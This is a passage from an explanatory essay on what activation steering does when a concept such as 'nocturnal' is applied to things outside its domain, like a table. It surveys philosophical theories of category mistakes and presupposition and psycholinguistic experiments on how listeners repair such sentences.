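# What steering a concept does outside the domain where that concept applies

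## Steering a model, and the things to which a concept applies

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing its trained weights. The person steering picks a concept, such as honesty or the French language, finds a direction in the activations that corresponds to it, and shifts the activations along that direction. Much of the research on steering concerns concepts that could apply to whatever the model is writing about. Many ordinary concepts apply to fewer things. An owl is nocturnal and a robin is not, but "nocturnal" does not apply to an oak table, and it is not obvious what steering toward "nocturnal" should do to a sentence about a table.

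### How steering works

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. According to *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025), an embedding layer first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers. Further layers rewrite these vectors in sequence, and a readout step turns the last result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model draws the next token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The vectors between the embedding and readout steps are the model's activations, one for each token position at each layer. Researchers call the running representation that passes from layer to layer the residual stream, and most steering acts there.

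To obtain a steering vector, they usually start from contrast pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ in one attribute. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, give a typical recipe. Take N prompts and give each one two responses, one that shows the behaviour in question and one that does not. Run the model on all of them, record the activations at a chosen layer, and average the differences:

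v = (1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

Here aᵢ⁺ is the activation for the i-th prompt with the response that shows the behaviour, and aᵢ⁻ is the activation for the same prompt with the other response. The average of the differences equals the difference between the two averages, hence the name "difference of means". The texts therefore don't need to come in pairs, and *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) gives the formula for two separate sets of prompts. The subtraction removes whatever the two sets have in common on average.

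Steering itself is a single addition. While the model processes a new text, its activation h at the chosen layer changes to

h ← h + αv

and the later layers carry on from the altered value. The coefficient α sets how strong the push is, and a negative coefficient pushes away from the behaviour. Finding a good layer and a good coefficient normally takes trial and error: for each behaviour and model, Hundia and colleagues compared 22 layers and five coefficients between 1 and 10, or 110 steered runs. Too weak a push changes nothing, and too strong a push wrecks the text. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, measured the coefficient against the typical size of an activation at the layer. Vectors for mathematical concepts worked as intended only up to about 0.55 of that size, and beyond it the model wrote incoherently.

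Steering adds the same vector to a model's activations whether or not the concept applies to the text. A "nocturnal" vector, for example, is added to the activations for "table" just as it is to those for "owl". *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that the effect on the output depends on the state to which the vector is added and on what the remaining layers then compute. If the model treats "table" and "owl" differently, the difference arises in those later layers.

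Sparse autoencoders are a second source of vectors. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few components, called features, drawn from a very large set. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three of them on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, but on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token. Each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and some correspond to recognisable things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers can steer with a feature by adding its direction to the activation (*SAEScientist-Bench*, 2026), and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that this can outperform simpler methods.

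The experimenter chooses both poles of a contrast pair, for instance nocturnal and diurnal animals, while a feature is only present or absent. If a model had a feature for nocturnal habits, its value would probably be zero both on a sentence about a robin and on a sentence about a table, so the feature alone would not separate "false" from "does not apply".

### True, false and not applicable

Suppose someone makes a "nocturnal" vector by contrasting sentences about owls and bushbabies with sentences about robins, then adds it to a model as the model continues "The oak table stands by the window and". If the text were about an unnamed bird, the vector would be meant to make "owl" more likely and "robin" less likely. There is no corresponding pair of words for the table.

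The domain of a concept is the set of things of which the concept can be true or false. In a 1964 summary reproduced in Corazzon's *Complete Bibliography of Fred Sommers*, the philosopher Fred Sommers defined the category of a property in nearly the same way, as the set of individuals to which one can "significantly" ascribe it. "Nocturnal" is true of the owl and false of the robin, which is active by day, but it does not apply to a table. In a sense the table is not nocturnal, but it is not diurnal either, whereas the robin is not nocturnal because it is diurnal. Sommers made the same point with "older than the square root of 2", which is neither true nor false of anything.

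A concept can be false of a thing in its domain, even necessarily false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Category Mistakes* gives the example "Two is odd", which is necessarily false but sounds very different from "The number two is blue". Only the second is a category mistake, a sentence that applies a predicate to the wrong kind of thing. A domain can also include things that fit neither pole of a set of contrast pairs. Animals that are active at twilight, or at scattered hours of day and night, are in the domain of "nocturnal" even though the word is false of them, and a vector made from owls and robins is built without them.

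Some concepts have wider domains than others. An owl and a table can both be heavy or old, but a concept about daily habits, such as being nocturnal, can apply only to the owl. Sommers held that in a coherent ontology, if two domains overlap, one must contain the other. Whether or not this holds in general, it holds here, since the things that can be nocturnal are a small subset of the things that can be heavy.

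The most widely applicable concepts suit almost any text. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) makes a vector for a language by contrasting examples in that language with examples in all the others. A sentence about a table can be in French as easily as a sentence about an owl. Politeness is similar. The closest concept to it among the 150 in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) is a consistently formal tone, which is one of those that are easy to steer in many cases. French and formality are properties of the text itself, whereas "nocturnal" is a property of something the text describes, so for French and formality it hardly matters whether the text is about an owl or a table. In the same set of 150, a response with exactly three bullet points seemed impossible to steer toward, although any response could have three bullet points, so failure to steer does not show that a concept does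 not apply.

A topic differs from a property such as "nocturnal" because it need not be true of anything already in the text; the text only has to mention it. In 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude in which engineers had turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, when a user asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. In a description of a room, the bridge could appear in the view from the window without making the description of the table absurd. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) tests a "weddings" vector on sentences that have nothing to do with weddings, but being off topic is a weaker condition than being outside a domain. A "nocturnal" vector might act like a topic vector and fill the room with moonlight, which would be a different result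 from describing the table as sleeping by day.

### Out-of-domain and out-of-distribution

Machine-learning researchers call an input out-of-distribution when it is unlike a method's data and the method may therefore fail on it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses the term for contexts that differ from those in which the vector was extracted, for example because the prompt has changed. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and Lynch, 2024) found that vectors often carry over to such contexts, but that for several concepts reasonable changes to the prompt made them fail. An input is out-of-domain when it is about things to which the concept does not apply. An input can be out-of-distribution without being out-of-domain, since changing the prompt in these ways leaves the concept as applicable as before,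 and it can also be out-of-domain without being out-of-distribution.

Whether a concept applies to something is a separate question from whether a text is out-of-distribution for the steering vector. For example, a "nocturnal" vector made from short English multiple-choice questions about animals could be used on a German poem about an owl. The poem is far out-of-distribution, but "nocturnal" still applies to the owl. Conversely, every text in the contrast pairs could end with the same sentence about furniture: "The owl hunts at night. The oak table stands in the hall." The vector's source data would then include text about tables, but "nocturnal" still would not apply to a table. The running example is also ordinary English, so its activations are unremarkable until someone adds the vector.

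A large coefficient can push the activations outside the range that ordinary text produces, whatever the text is about. If a steered model writes nonsense about a table, this is therefore only weak evidence that the cause is the concept not applying to tables, unless the same vector at the same coefficient leaves text about an owl, to which the concept does apply, coherent.

### Where the domain ends

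Night-blooming plants are harder to place inside or outside the domain than tables. They open their flowers in the evening or at night and close them during the day, and "nocturnal" and "diurnal" are both established terms for plants. So they belong in the domain, even though the words here describe when flowers open rather than when animals wake and sleep. A vector made from owls and robins might still fail on these plants, and that would be an out-of-distribution failure.

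"Nocturnal bus" sounds like a joke about the night bus, and it is intelligible because buses have hours of service and the night bus contrasts with the day bus. The case for a robot vacuum cleaner with a schedule is stronger, because the same machine runs and rests. An owner who sets it to start at two in the morning might well call it nocturnal, and could make that false by moving the start to noon. Ordinary usage does not settle whether to treat both as loose talk and keep the domain to living things, or to extend the domain to everything with a daily cycle of activity. A useful check is whether we can say what it would mean for the thing to be diurnal instead, as we can for the vacuum cleaner and the bus but not for the table.

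Whether a thing falls inside a concept's domain depends on context, and the edge of the domain is vague even when the context is fixed. An oak table is normally outside the domain of "nocturnal", but in a fairy tale where the furniture wakes at midnight and dances, the table is nocturnal, and one that rises at dawn is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the more everyday example of "The priest is pregnant", which is odd only where speakers assume that all priests are men.

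For a language model, the context is the text so far, and the eight words about the oak table could also begin a fairy tale. If the steered model then wrote that the table wakes at dusk, this could be a category mistake in a plain description or a good sentence in a story that the steering had helped to start. The story reading would be much less plausible if the prompt opened like a furniture catalogue.

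### The question

Suppose someone makes a steering vector for a concept, such as "nocturnal", from texts about things in its domain, in this case animals. They add the vector, with a given coefficient at a given layer, while the model continues a text about something outside that domain, such as a table, in a context that gives no reason to stretch the concept. The question is how the probabilities of the possible continuations change, compared with the same model unsteered and with the same steering on a text about an owl. The vector might have almost no effect. It might introduce animals or darkness without changing how the model describes the table, lead the model to describe the table itself as asleep by day, or only make the prose worse. The comparison with the owl is necessary because steering is unreliable even where the concept applies. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found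 in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that about a third of test samples moved in the wrong direction.

No published experiment appears to test this directly. In the closest one, Gangloff added vectors for 53 mathematical concepts while two models answered 40 prompts that involve no such concept, such as "How many seconds are in a week?" At a coefficient of 0.3, the text shifted along the concept's own vector in the intended direction for 48 of the 53 concepts in the larger model and 36 in the smaller. But in the smaller model, the concept's name appeared at most 0.01 times per 100 words. On texts about a closely related, narrower concept, adding the vector for the broader concept raised the frequency of the broader concept's name from 0.51 to 0.73 per 100 words. Steering therefore seems to take effect only where the concept is already relevant. However,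 an algebraic ring is merely irrelevant to the number of seconds in a week, and mathematical vectors generally steer weakly, so the result may not transfer to owls and tables.

*Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) uses vectors to steer completions of 30 sentence beginnings toward improbable, impossible or inconceivable events. The unsteered model assigned lower probability to the resulting words at each step from improbable to inconceivable. Steering can evidently make a model write about impossible things when the vector is built to do so. A "nocturnal" vector is built to favour owls over robins, so any absurd text it produced about the table would be a by-product.

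## Category mistakes and what predicates presuppose

"The table is nocturnal" is a category mistake, like the more usual examples "The number two is green" and "The theory of relativity is eating breakfast". Philosophers and linguists have argued about such sentences for most of a century. Almost everyone agrees that they are odd, but they disagree about whether the sentences are ungrammatical, meaningless, false or defective in some other way.

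### Why they are hard to define

"2 + 2 = 5" is necessarily false, but it is an ordinary sentence. A child could believe it, and its negation, "2 + 2 is not 5", is true and unremarkable. "The number two is green" is odd, and its negation, "The number two is not green", is about as odd.

Asher (2014), in *Selectional Restrictions, Types and Categories*, proposes another test: whether a competent speaker could believe the sentence. Famous mathematicians have believed necessary falsehoods. Someone could also believe that tigers are robots and dissect one to find out, even if tigers are necessarily animals. It is much harder to make sense of someone believing that tigers are literally financial institutions. The test isn't decisive, since a philosopher could presumably argue sincerely that numbers have colours.

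The obvious definitions of a category mistake fail. One dictionary defines it as assigning to something a quality that can "properly" belong only to things of another category. Ofra Magidor, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry and is a party to the dispute, points out that this definition depends entirely on what "properly" means. If it means "truly", then "Two is odd" is a category mistake, because only odd numbers are truly odd. If it means "grammatically", then "the boys eats" is a category mistake too. A definition such as "grammatical but meaningless" assumes that one of the disputed theories is true.

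Gilbert Ryle, who coined the term "category mistake", hoped to use these mistakes to find the categories. "Saturday is in bed" is a category mistake and "Gilbert Ryle is in bed" is not, so Saturday and Ryle belong to different categories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Category Mistakes*, J. J. Smart objected that this method produces far too many categories. For instance, Hebrew has a verb for putting on socks, and using it for gloves is a category mistake. By Ryle's method, socks and gloves would be different basic kinds of being, as Saturday and Ryle are.

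Most authors therefore identify category mistakes by example, as sentences that are odd in the way "The number two is blue" is. The oddness can depend on context. "That is green" is ordinary when the speaker is pointing at a pen, but a category mistake when "that" refers to the number two. Several of the theories below have trouble with this sentence.

### Ungrammatical, meaningless or without content

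In 1957 Noam Chomsky held that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but meaningless. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), he treated such sentences as ungrammatical. Nouns carry features such as "+animate" or "−abstract", and verbs and adjectives combine only with nouns that have the right features. "Admire" needs an animate subject, so "Sincerity admires the boy" breaks a rule of grammar. "The table is nocturnal" breaks the same kind of rule if "nocturnal" also needs an animate subject. Chomsky's main argument was that English grammar seems to need these features anyway, to explain why we say "the boy who" but "the book which".

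The Hebrew verb is a problem for this account too, because the grammar would need a feature for being a sock, which no other rule of grammar uses. In addition, ungrammatical strings stay ungrammatical inside a report, as in "John dreamt that rides boy the on", whereas "John dreamt that the number two is green" is a good sentence and might be true. Finally, whether a sentence is grammatical should not depend on what the speaker is pointing at, but the oddness of "That is green" does. *Magidor on Category Mistakes and Context* (2020) answers this last objection using type theory, a family of logical systems in which every expression has a type and the rules for forming a sentence depend on context. The answer is consistent, but it broadens "grammar" to include what a conversation is about.

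Ryle thought category mistakes were grammatical but meaningless, and most linguists probably still agree. The idea owes much to Bertrand Russell, who blocked paradoxes about sets that are members of themselves by ruling that sentences ascribing such membership are meaningless. Ryle hoped to dispose of the mind-body problem in a similar way. W. V. Quine considered the approach "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences".

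One reason to think category mistakes are meaningless is that many of them seem to make no sense. The view would also supply the missing definition of a category mistake, since category mistakes would plausibly be the only sentences that are grammatical but meaningless. However, a sentence keeps its meaning from one context to another. "The thing I am thinking about is green" is meaningful when the speaker is thinking about a table, so it must also be meaningful when the speaker is thinking about the number two.

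The view that category mistakes are meaningless also conflicts with a simple theory of how sentences get their meanings. For "The owl is nocturnal", the theory assigns "the owl" an object and "is nocturnal" a function from objects to truth values. The sentence then means that the function gives the value "true" for that object. But "the table" also stands for an object, so the theory gives "The table is nocturnal" a meaning by the same rule. Defenders of the meaninglessness view would have to add a restriction that excludes all category mistakes and nothing else. They would also have to explain metaphors such as "The poem is pregnant", which on many theories depend on a literal meaning.

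A more cautious view is that category mistakes have a meaning but no content, where content is the claim a sentence makes in a given context. "I am tall" has the same meaning whoever says it, but its content is about Sophie when Sophie says it and about Jim when Jim does. Similarly, "That is green" could keep its meaning but make no claim when "that" refers to the number two. This view can therefore explain how the same sentence is a category mistake in one context but not in another.

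Some defenders think the content is missing because nothing in the context settles which property "green" stands for when it is applied to a number. But in "This pen is green. So is the number two", the first sentence settles the property, and the second is still odd. Others hold that the property and the number each have a content but that the two do not combine. Magidor's entry argues against this view by again using the sentence "The thing I am thinking about is green". When someone thinking about a table says this, the sentence makes a perfectly good claim. We can then ask whether that same claim would be true if the speaker had been thinking about the number two. The claim would then ascribe a colour to a number, so a number and a colour can evidently combine into a claim.

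### Neither true nor false

Perhaps "The table is nocturnal" expresses a claim that is neither true nor false. This view fits the earlier description of a domain as the things a concept can be true or false of, and it avoids the objections about context, dreams and metaphor.

James Shaw has offered an independent argument that category mistakes lack truth values. Suppose Bob's yard contains some trees and a pile of planks. "Bob burned everything in his yard" is about both the trees and the planks, but "Bob uprooted everything in his yard and burned it" seems to be only about the trees. Shaw argues that listeners look for an interpretation on which the sentence has a truth value, and "Bob uprooted the planks" has none. Poppy Mankowitz found a counterexample in which Xerxes untangles the cables on his desk and puts them in a drawer, but leaves the books and papers where they are. "Xerxes untangled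 and put away everything on his desk" sounds false, so listeners have not restricted "everything" to things one can untangle.

Anyone who accepts sentences without truth values needs rules for the longer sentences that contain them. Logicians have proposed at least three systems:

- In weak Kleene logic, a sentence has no truth value if any part of it has none.
- Strong Kleene logic lets the other parts decide where they can. If 1 stands for true, 0 for false and ½ for neither, "not A" has the value 1 − A, "A and B" has the smaller of the two values, and "A or B" has the larger. "If A then B" counts as "not A, or B".
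- Richmond Thomason's 1972 system uses supervaluations. It gives each category mistake an arbitrary truth value, works out the longer sentence by ordinary logic, and repeats this for every possible choice. The longer sentence is true if it comes out true every time, false if it comes out false every time, and otherwise neither.

The table gives the results for some sentences about an oak table, assuming that "The table is nocturnal" is neither true nor false and that "Tables have daily rhythms" is false.

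| Sentence | Weak Kleene | Strong Kleene | Supervaluations | How it sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The table is not nocturnal | neither | neither | neither | odd |
| If tables have daily rhythms, this one is nocturnal | neither | true | true | acceptable |
| Something is nocturnal | neither | true | true | acceptable |
| The table is nocturnal and Lisbon is the capital of France | neither | false | false | odd |
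| Either the table is nocturnal or it is not | neither | neither | true | odd |

If a sentence is odd exactly when a category mistake leaves it without a truth value, none of the other columns matches the last one. Weak Kleene logic makes too many sentences odd, including "Something is nocturnal", which has no truth value there because the table is one of the things it is about. Strong Kleene logic and supervaluations make too few odd, because the falsehood about Lisbon is enough to make the fourth sentence false. People's judgements about that sentence are less firm than about the others, so it is weaker evidence. Supervaluations do keep every sentence of the form "A or not A" true, which was part of Thomason's aim.

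Timothy Williamson has a more general argument against the view that some claims are neither true nor false. It starts from two principles: the claim that *p* is true if and only if *p*, and false if and only if not *p*. Suppose the claim is neither. Since it isn't true, the first principle gives not *p*. Since it isn't false, the second gives not not *p*, which is a contradiction. Defenders of truth-value gaps have to give up one of the principles, and the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") may already be a reason to do so. Manuel García-Carpintero, reviewing Magidor's *Category Mistakes* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, thinks the principles are convincing only for unproblematic sentences. He also asks how anyone could find out that "Two is green" is false, other than by stipulating it.

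### False, and pointless to say

In 1954 Arthur Prior complained that philosophers treated anyone who thought category mistakes were simply false as a heretic. People who hold this view can explain why category mistakes sound odd using Paul Grice's rules of conversation, which require speakers not to say what they believe to be false and to be as informative as the occasion demands. Nobody could sincerely assert "The table is nocturnal" because it is so obviously false, and "The table is not nocturnal" is too obviously true to be informative.

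The Gricean view has the advantage of needing no special theory of meaning. But "2 + 2 = 5" is just as obviously false as a category mistake, and nobody is tempted to call it meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia also considers the claim that the temperature in London is either green or zero degrees. On the Gricean view, the first alternative is obviously false, so the whole claim is true when the temperature is zero and false otherwise. The claim is informative and a speaker could sincerely believe it, but it still sounds like a category mistake.

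### Presupposition

"George stopped smoking" and "George didn't stop smoking" both take for granted that George used to smoke, so either would be strange to say to people who know that he never smoked. A presupposition is something that a sentence and its negation both take for granted. On the presuppositional account, "nocturnal" works similarly. "The table is nocturnal" and "The table is not nocturnal" both presuppose something about the table, which we can assume for now is that it has a daily rhythm, and both are odd because nobody accepts that it does.

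The evidence comes from how presuppositions behave in longer sentences, which linguists call projection. If a sentence *s* presupposes *p*, then "not *s*" also presupposes *p*, but "*p* and *s*" and "if *p* then *s*" do not, because their first clause already states or supposes *p*. So "George used to smoke, and he stopped" is acceptable even to listeners who knew nothing about his habits.

Here *s* is "The table is nocturnal" and *p* is "The table has a daily rhythm". The negation, "The table is not nocturnal", should be as odd as the original, and it is. "The robin is not nocturnal" has the same form but is ordinary, because robins have daily rhythms. "Tables have daily rhythms, and this one is nocturnal" begins with a falsehood, but the rest is no longer odd in the same way. One can dispute "If tables have daily rhythms, this one is nocturnal", for instance by asking why the table should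 not be diurnal. A conjunction keeps the presuppositions of its first half, so "The table is nocturnal and Lisbon is the capital of France" should be odd. The Kleene and supervaluation systems could not predict this without making too many other sentences odd.

"The table is not nocturnal" can sound true, as when someone says "Of course it's not nocturnal, it's a table!" The presuppositional account can treat this like "Jill is not happy, she is elated", where the speaker rejects the word "happy" as unsuitable without denying that Jill is happy.

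Other tests also suggest that predicates like "nocturnal" carry presuppositions. A listener can object to a presupposition with "Hey, wait a minute, I had no idea that...", but the same words sound wrong as an objection to the main point of a sentence. "Hey, wait a minute, I had no idea that tables have daily rhythms" is a natural answer to "The table is nocturnal". Presuppositions also survive in questions, which would explain why "Is the table nocturnal?" is odd. Order matters too. "This is green, and what is more, it can have a colour" is odd because the second part asserts what the first already presupposes.

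A simpler theory would make the requirement part of what a speaker asserts, so that "nocturnal" meant "has a daily rhythm and is active at night". Asher argues that such theories give the wrong truth conditions for negated sentences. If part of the meaning of "hit" were that both parties are physical objects, "John didn't hit Mary" would be true whenever John was not a physical object. Similarly, "The table is not nocturnal" would be true because tables have no daily rhythm, so it should sound no worse than "The robin is not nocturnal".

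Supporters of the presuppositional account disagree about whether a sentence still has a truth value when its presupposition fails. Magidor (2016), in *Response to Abrusán, Shaw, and Elbourne*, holds that the sentence is still true or false and is merely inappropriate, while others hold that it is neither true nor false. The answer may not be the same for all presuppositions. "I had breakfast with the king of France" seems plainly false, although France has no king. Yablo, in *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure*, opens by promising to discuss the problem of presupposition failure, then denies that there is one. The denial implies that the opening sentence has a false presupposition, but the sentence seems unharmed.

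### What "nocturnal" presupposes

Nicholas Asher and Magidor both explain category mistakes in terms of presupposition, but they disagree about what predicates presuppose. In *Types and Lexical Semantics* (2013), Asher holds that a predicate presupposes that its subject is of a certain type, typically a very general one such as physical object, event or agent. "Green" would then presuppose that its subject is a physical object. Magidor thinks the presuppositions are more specific, so that "green" presupposes that its subject has a colour, and "prime" that its subject is either prime or composite.

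Magidor's main evidence comes from short speeches. A mathematician says that polynomials (expressions such as x² + 1), like numbers, are prime or composite, and adds that this polynomial is prime. A philosopher says that afterimages, the patches we see after looking at a bright light, have colours although they are not concrete objects, and adds that this one is green. Neither speech is odd. On the type view, however, both should end in category mistakes, because a polynomial is not a number and an afterimage is not a concrete object. Listeners cannot be ignoring the mismatch, because the speaker has just drawn attention to it. On Magidor's view, the speeches work because the first sentence of each supplies exactly what the second presupposes.

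A defender of types who says that "prime" requires a mathematical object, not specifically a number, would still not rule out "2.145 is prime", which Magidor counts as a category mistake. The wider type may also be too narrow, because Williamson has applied "prime" and "composite" to conditions, which need not be mathematical. He may have been using the words in a different, related sense, and perhaps the mathematician is too.

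Asher could also reply that the mathematician's first sentence resets the type that "prime" requires. He accepts that what speakers assert can sometimes reset a type, as in "If numbers were physical objects, then the number two could have been red". But the mathematician never says that polynomials are numbers, only that they are prime or composite. If that is enough to reset the type, it is hard to see what the type adds to Magidor's presupposition.

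The case for types rests partly on their ability to explain other phenomena. Abrusán (2016), in *Coercion and pragmatic presuppositions*, asks whether Magidor's theory could also explain coercion, in which a word's meaning shifts to fit a neighbouring word, as when "finished the book" means "finished reading the book". Linguists have argued that coercion requires presuppositions that are part of word meanings and affect how those meanings combine. Magidor replies that "finish" may accept either an event or an object, and that different phenomena can have different explanations.

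Neither author discusses "nocturnal", but it is a good test of their views. A table is a physical object, so if "nocturnal" presupposed only a physical object, "The table is nocturnal" would be an ordinary falsehood. Asher would need a narrower type, probably animals or living things. A robot vacuum cleaner that starts at two in the morning would then be a counterexample, like the polynomial. Its owner could say, "Animals aren't the only things that keep regular hours. This vacuum cleaner is nocturnal", without suggesting that it is alive.

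For Magidor, the closest parallel to "prime or composite" would be "nocturnal or diurnal". That is too narrow, because an animal active at twilight is neither, yet "It isn't nocturnal" is true of it and not odd. "Prime or composite" is too narrow in the same way, because the number one is neither, yet "One is not prime" is an ordinary truth. A better candidate for what "nocturnal" presupposes is "has a daily pattern of activity", which covers twilight animals, night-blooming plants and the vacuum cleaner, and excludes the table.

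An animal with no daily pattern would be a harder case for this proposal. Suppose a fish in a lightless cave is active at random times. On the specific view, "The fish is not nocturnal" should be about as odd as "The table is not nocturnal", but it would probably sound better to many people. Perhaps listeners assume that any animal has some pattern until they learn otherwise, or perhaps the fish's being an animal does make the sentence less odd. The vacuum cleaner example favours Magidor's view and the fish example gives some support to Asher's, but neither is as clear as the polynomial example.

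### Who or what decides whether the presupposition holds

Asher holds that the lexicon, a speaker's stored knowledge of words, assigns each word a type, and that these types determine whether a subject fits a predicate. This works well for "table" and "owl", but the lexicon can't determine that "the thing I am thinking about" is a number. Magidor adds that "The person whom John wrongly believed to be female is pregnant" can be as odd as "This male is pregnant", although it is hard to see how the lexicon could give the whole subject phrase the type "male".

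Another possibility is that the facts determine whether a presupposition is violated. "The thing Jill is thinking about is green" would then satisfy its presupposition when Jill has a table in mind and violate it when she has the number two in mind. However, if it is a table and everyone in the conversation is convinced that it is the number two, the sentence will still sound odd to them.

Magidor therefore follows Robert Stalnaker in looking to what the participants in a conversation take for granted. This fits "The priest is pregnant", which is odd only to people who assume that all priests are men. The word "priest" can mean the same to them as to people who know of churches that ordain women, and the facts about the priesthood can be the same too, so the difference lies in what the speakers assume. Someone who explains the oddness by word meanings could reply that the sentence merely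 conflicts with a belief and is not a real category mistake. Someone who explains it by the facts could say that a sentence sounds odd when people believe, rightly or wrongly, that its presupposition is false. That would make almost the same predictions as Stalnaker's view, but less directly.

If shared assumptions determine which sentences are category mistakes, a category mistake can be true. Magidor suggests that "Space-time is curved" would have been a fairly typical category mistake before the theory of relativity, though it was true. She takes this as evidence against theories that say category mistakes are odd because they have no truth value. The shared-assumptions view implies that "The table is nocturnal" is odd because we take for granted that tables have no daily pattern of activity, and that it stops being odd in a fairy tale where the furniture wakes at midnight. The view also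 allows oddness to vary in degree. Saying that a rock thinks about relativity is less odd than saying that a number does, which Magidor attributes to listeners finding it easier to adjust their assumptions for the rock.

### Other failed presuppositions

"The king of France is bald" has a false presupposition, and so does "George stopped smoking" if he never smoked, but neither is a category mistake. The presuppositional account explains why category mistakes are odd, but not what distinguishes them from other sentences with false presuppositions. A. R. Libert argues that this is reason enough to reject the account. *The Presuppositional Account of Category Mistakes* (2017) is more favourable. It accepts that the account can help delineate the class of category mistakes, but argues that the account doesn't cover all of them.

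Asher's types offer one way to distinguish category mistakes from other presupposition failures, because we might learn from the lexicon that a number is not a physical object, but not whether George smoked. Another possibility is that the presupposition of a category mistake could not have been true. The number two could not have had a colour, whereas France could have had a king. But this answer excludes the pregnant priest, which is one of the best examples in favour of shared assumptions.

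In her 2013 book, Magidor tries to explain why category mistakes are odd, not to define them. She observes that they often sound worse than other failed presuppositions, and that "Relativity drinks procrastination" is arguably much odder than the sentence about the king. Accounts that use truth-value gaps have a similar problem, because many philosophers think vague sentences such as "John is tall" can also be neither true nor false. Shalom Lappin required any adequate theory to distinguish category mistakes from other sentences that lack a truth value, according to Hanna (1983) in *Summaries and comments on Lappin, S. Sorts, ontology and metaphor*.

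Category mistakes may also have nothing distinctive in common. Mankowitz (2023), in *Category Mistakes Electrified*, reviews experiments that recorded electrical activity in the brain while people read. In one, Dutch readers read that their trains were yellow (true), white (false) or sour (a category mistake). "White" and "sour" both produced a larger response than "yellow", with the same timing and a very similar form, and the response to "sour" was only slightly stronger than the response to "white". Another category mistake, about eggs that would only eat toast and jam, produced a different response, which researchers usually associate with grammar. Mankowitz concludes that either category mistakes share no unique defect or feeling, or these recordings cannot detect it. She thinks the recordings probably can't, since they reflect very general processes such as retrieving the meaning of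 a word.

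## How people and language models handle a predicate that does not fit

Most people who hear "The table is nocturnal" will try to make sense of it. They can change what they assume about the table or what they take the words to mean. Psychologists have used stories to measure how quickly listeners do this. Researchers have since run the same stories on language models, and have looked inside models for a sign that a predicate does not fit. A steered model may be able to make the same changes, in which case an odd sentence about a table could make sense on another reading.

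### Three repairs

Accommodation, a term David Lewis introduced in 1979, means adjusting the assumed background so that a presupposition holds. People do this routinely. When a stranger says "My sister lives in Leeds", listeners accept without objection that the stranger has a sister. Similarly, someone who hears "The table is nocturnal" can suppose that tables wake and sleep. "Table" and "nocturnal" keep their ordinary meanings, and the table now has the daily pattern of activity that "nocturnal" presupposes.

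If a speaker mentions their sister, listeners readily accept that the speaker has one, because many people do and the speaker ought to know. Listeners are slower to accept that furniture is alive, and normally want some sign of a fairy tale first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "The tree forgave the boy" as a category mistake that a story could easily contain. It also describes a popular view, going back to Lewis, that sentences about fiction carry an unspoken "according to the story". On that view, "The table is nocturnal" can be true of a fairy tale without anyone revising their beliefs about real tables.

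Coercion, as in "finished the book", changes the meaning of a word and leaves the background alone. The linguist James Pustejovsky proposed that our knowledge of the word "book" includes what books are for, so the phrase can mean "finished reading the book". People use tables for eating, working and playing cards, so "nocturnal" could come to mean "used at night". A café owner might call a table nocturnal if it is the one that stays empty until the late crowd arrives. The noun's meaning can change instead. A waiter who says "The ham sandwich left without paying" means the customer who ordered it, and "Table nine is nocturnal" could be about the people who always book table nine.

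The third repair is metaphor. A critic who calls a poem pregnant means it is rich in ideas, and a furniture dealer might call a table nocturnal because it is black, heavy and gloomy. On Grice's account, the literal claim is so plainly false or irrelevant that the listener looks for something else the speaker could have meant. Josef Stern holds that the context gives the individual word a new meaning, which makes metaphor look much like coercion. The distinction is not sharp, but coercion usually follows a standard link, such as that between an object and its use, while metaphor can draw on almost any resemblance.

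The text that follows often shows which repair a writer has made. "The table comes alive at night" could describe a living table (accommodation), a busy one (coercion) or an atmospheric one (metaphor). After accommodation, the writer might add that the table sleeps through breakfast; after coercion, that nobody sits at it before ten in the evening; and after a metaphor, the writer might describe its black lacquer. If a steered model wrote only the original sentence, we could not tell which kind of table it was describing.

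### A peanut in love

Nieuwland and Van Berkum (2006), in *When Peanuts Fall in Love*, tested how quickly a story can make a category mistake acceptable. Some theories of comprehension hold that listeners first combine the meanings of the words in a sentence and only then consider the wider context. If so, "The girl comforted the clock" should be hard to understand at first, even in a story about a depressed clock. Rival theories hold that context acts immediately, so the sentence need not cause any difficulty.

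To find out, they recorded the N400, a negative shift in scalp voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word begins. Every content word produces one, and it is larger when the word is harder to relate to what came before. In the first experiment, Dutch students listened to 60 six-sentence stories, each in one of two versions. In one story, a psychotherapist sees either a sailor or a yacht with emotional problems. In the yacht version, the yacht cries, the therapist consoles it, and it finally confesses that it is terrified of water.

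In the first sentence, objects such as the yacht produced a larger N400 than people such as the sailor. The difference was not significant in the third and fifth sentences. In the third sentence, though, the verb just before the noun, such as "consoled", still produced a slightly larger response in the stories about objects, perhaps because listeners expected the yacht and had not fully accepted it. This effect was gone by the fifth sentence.

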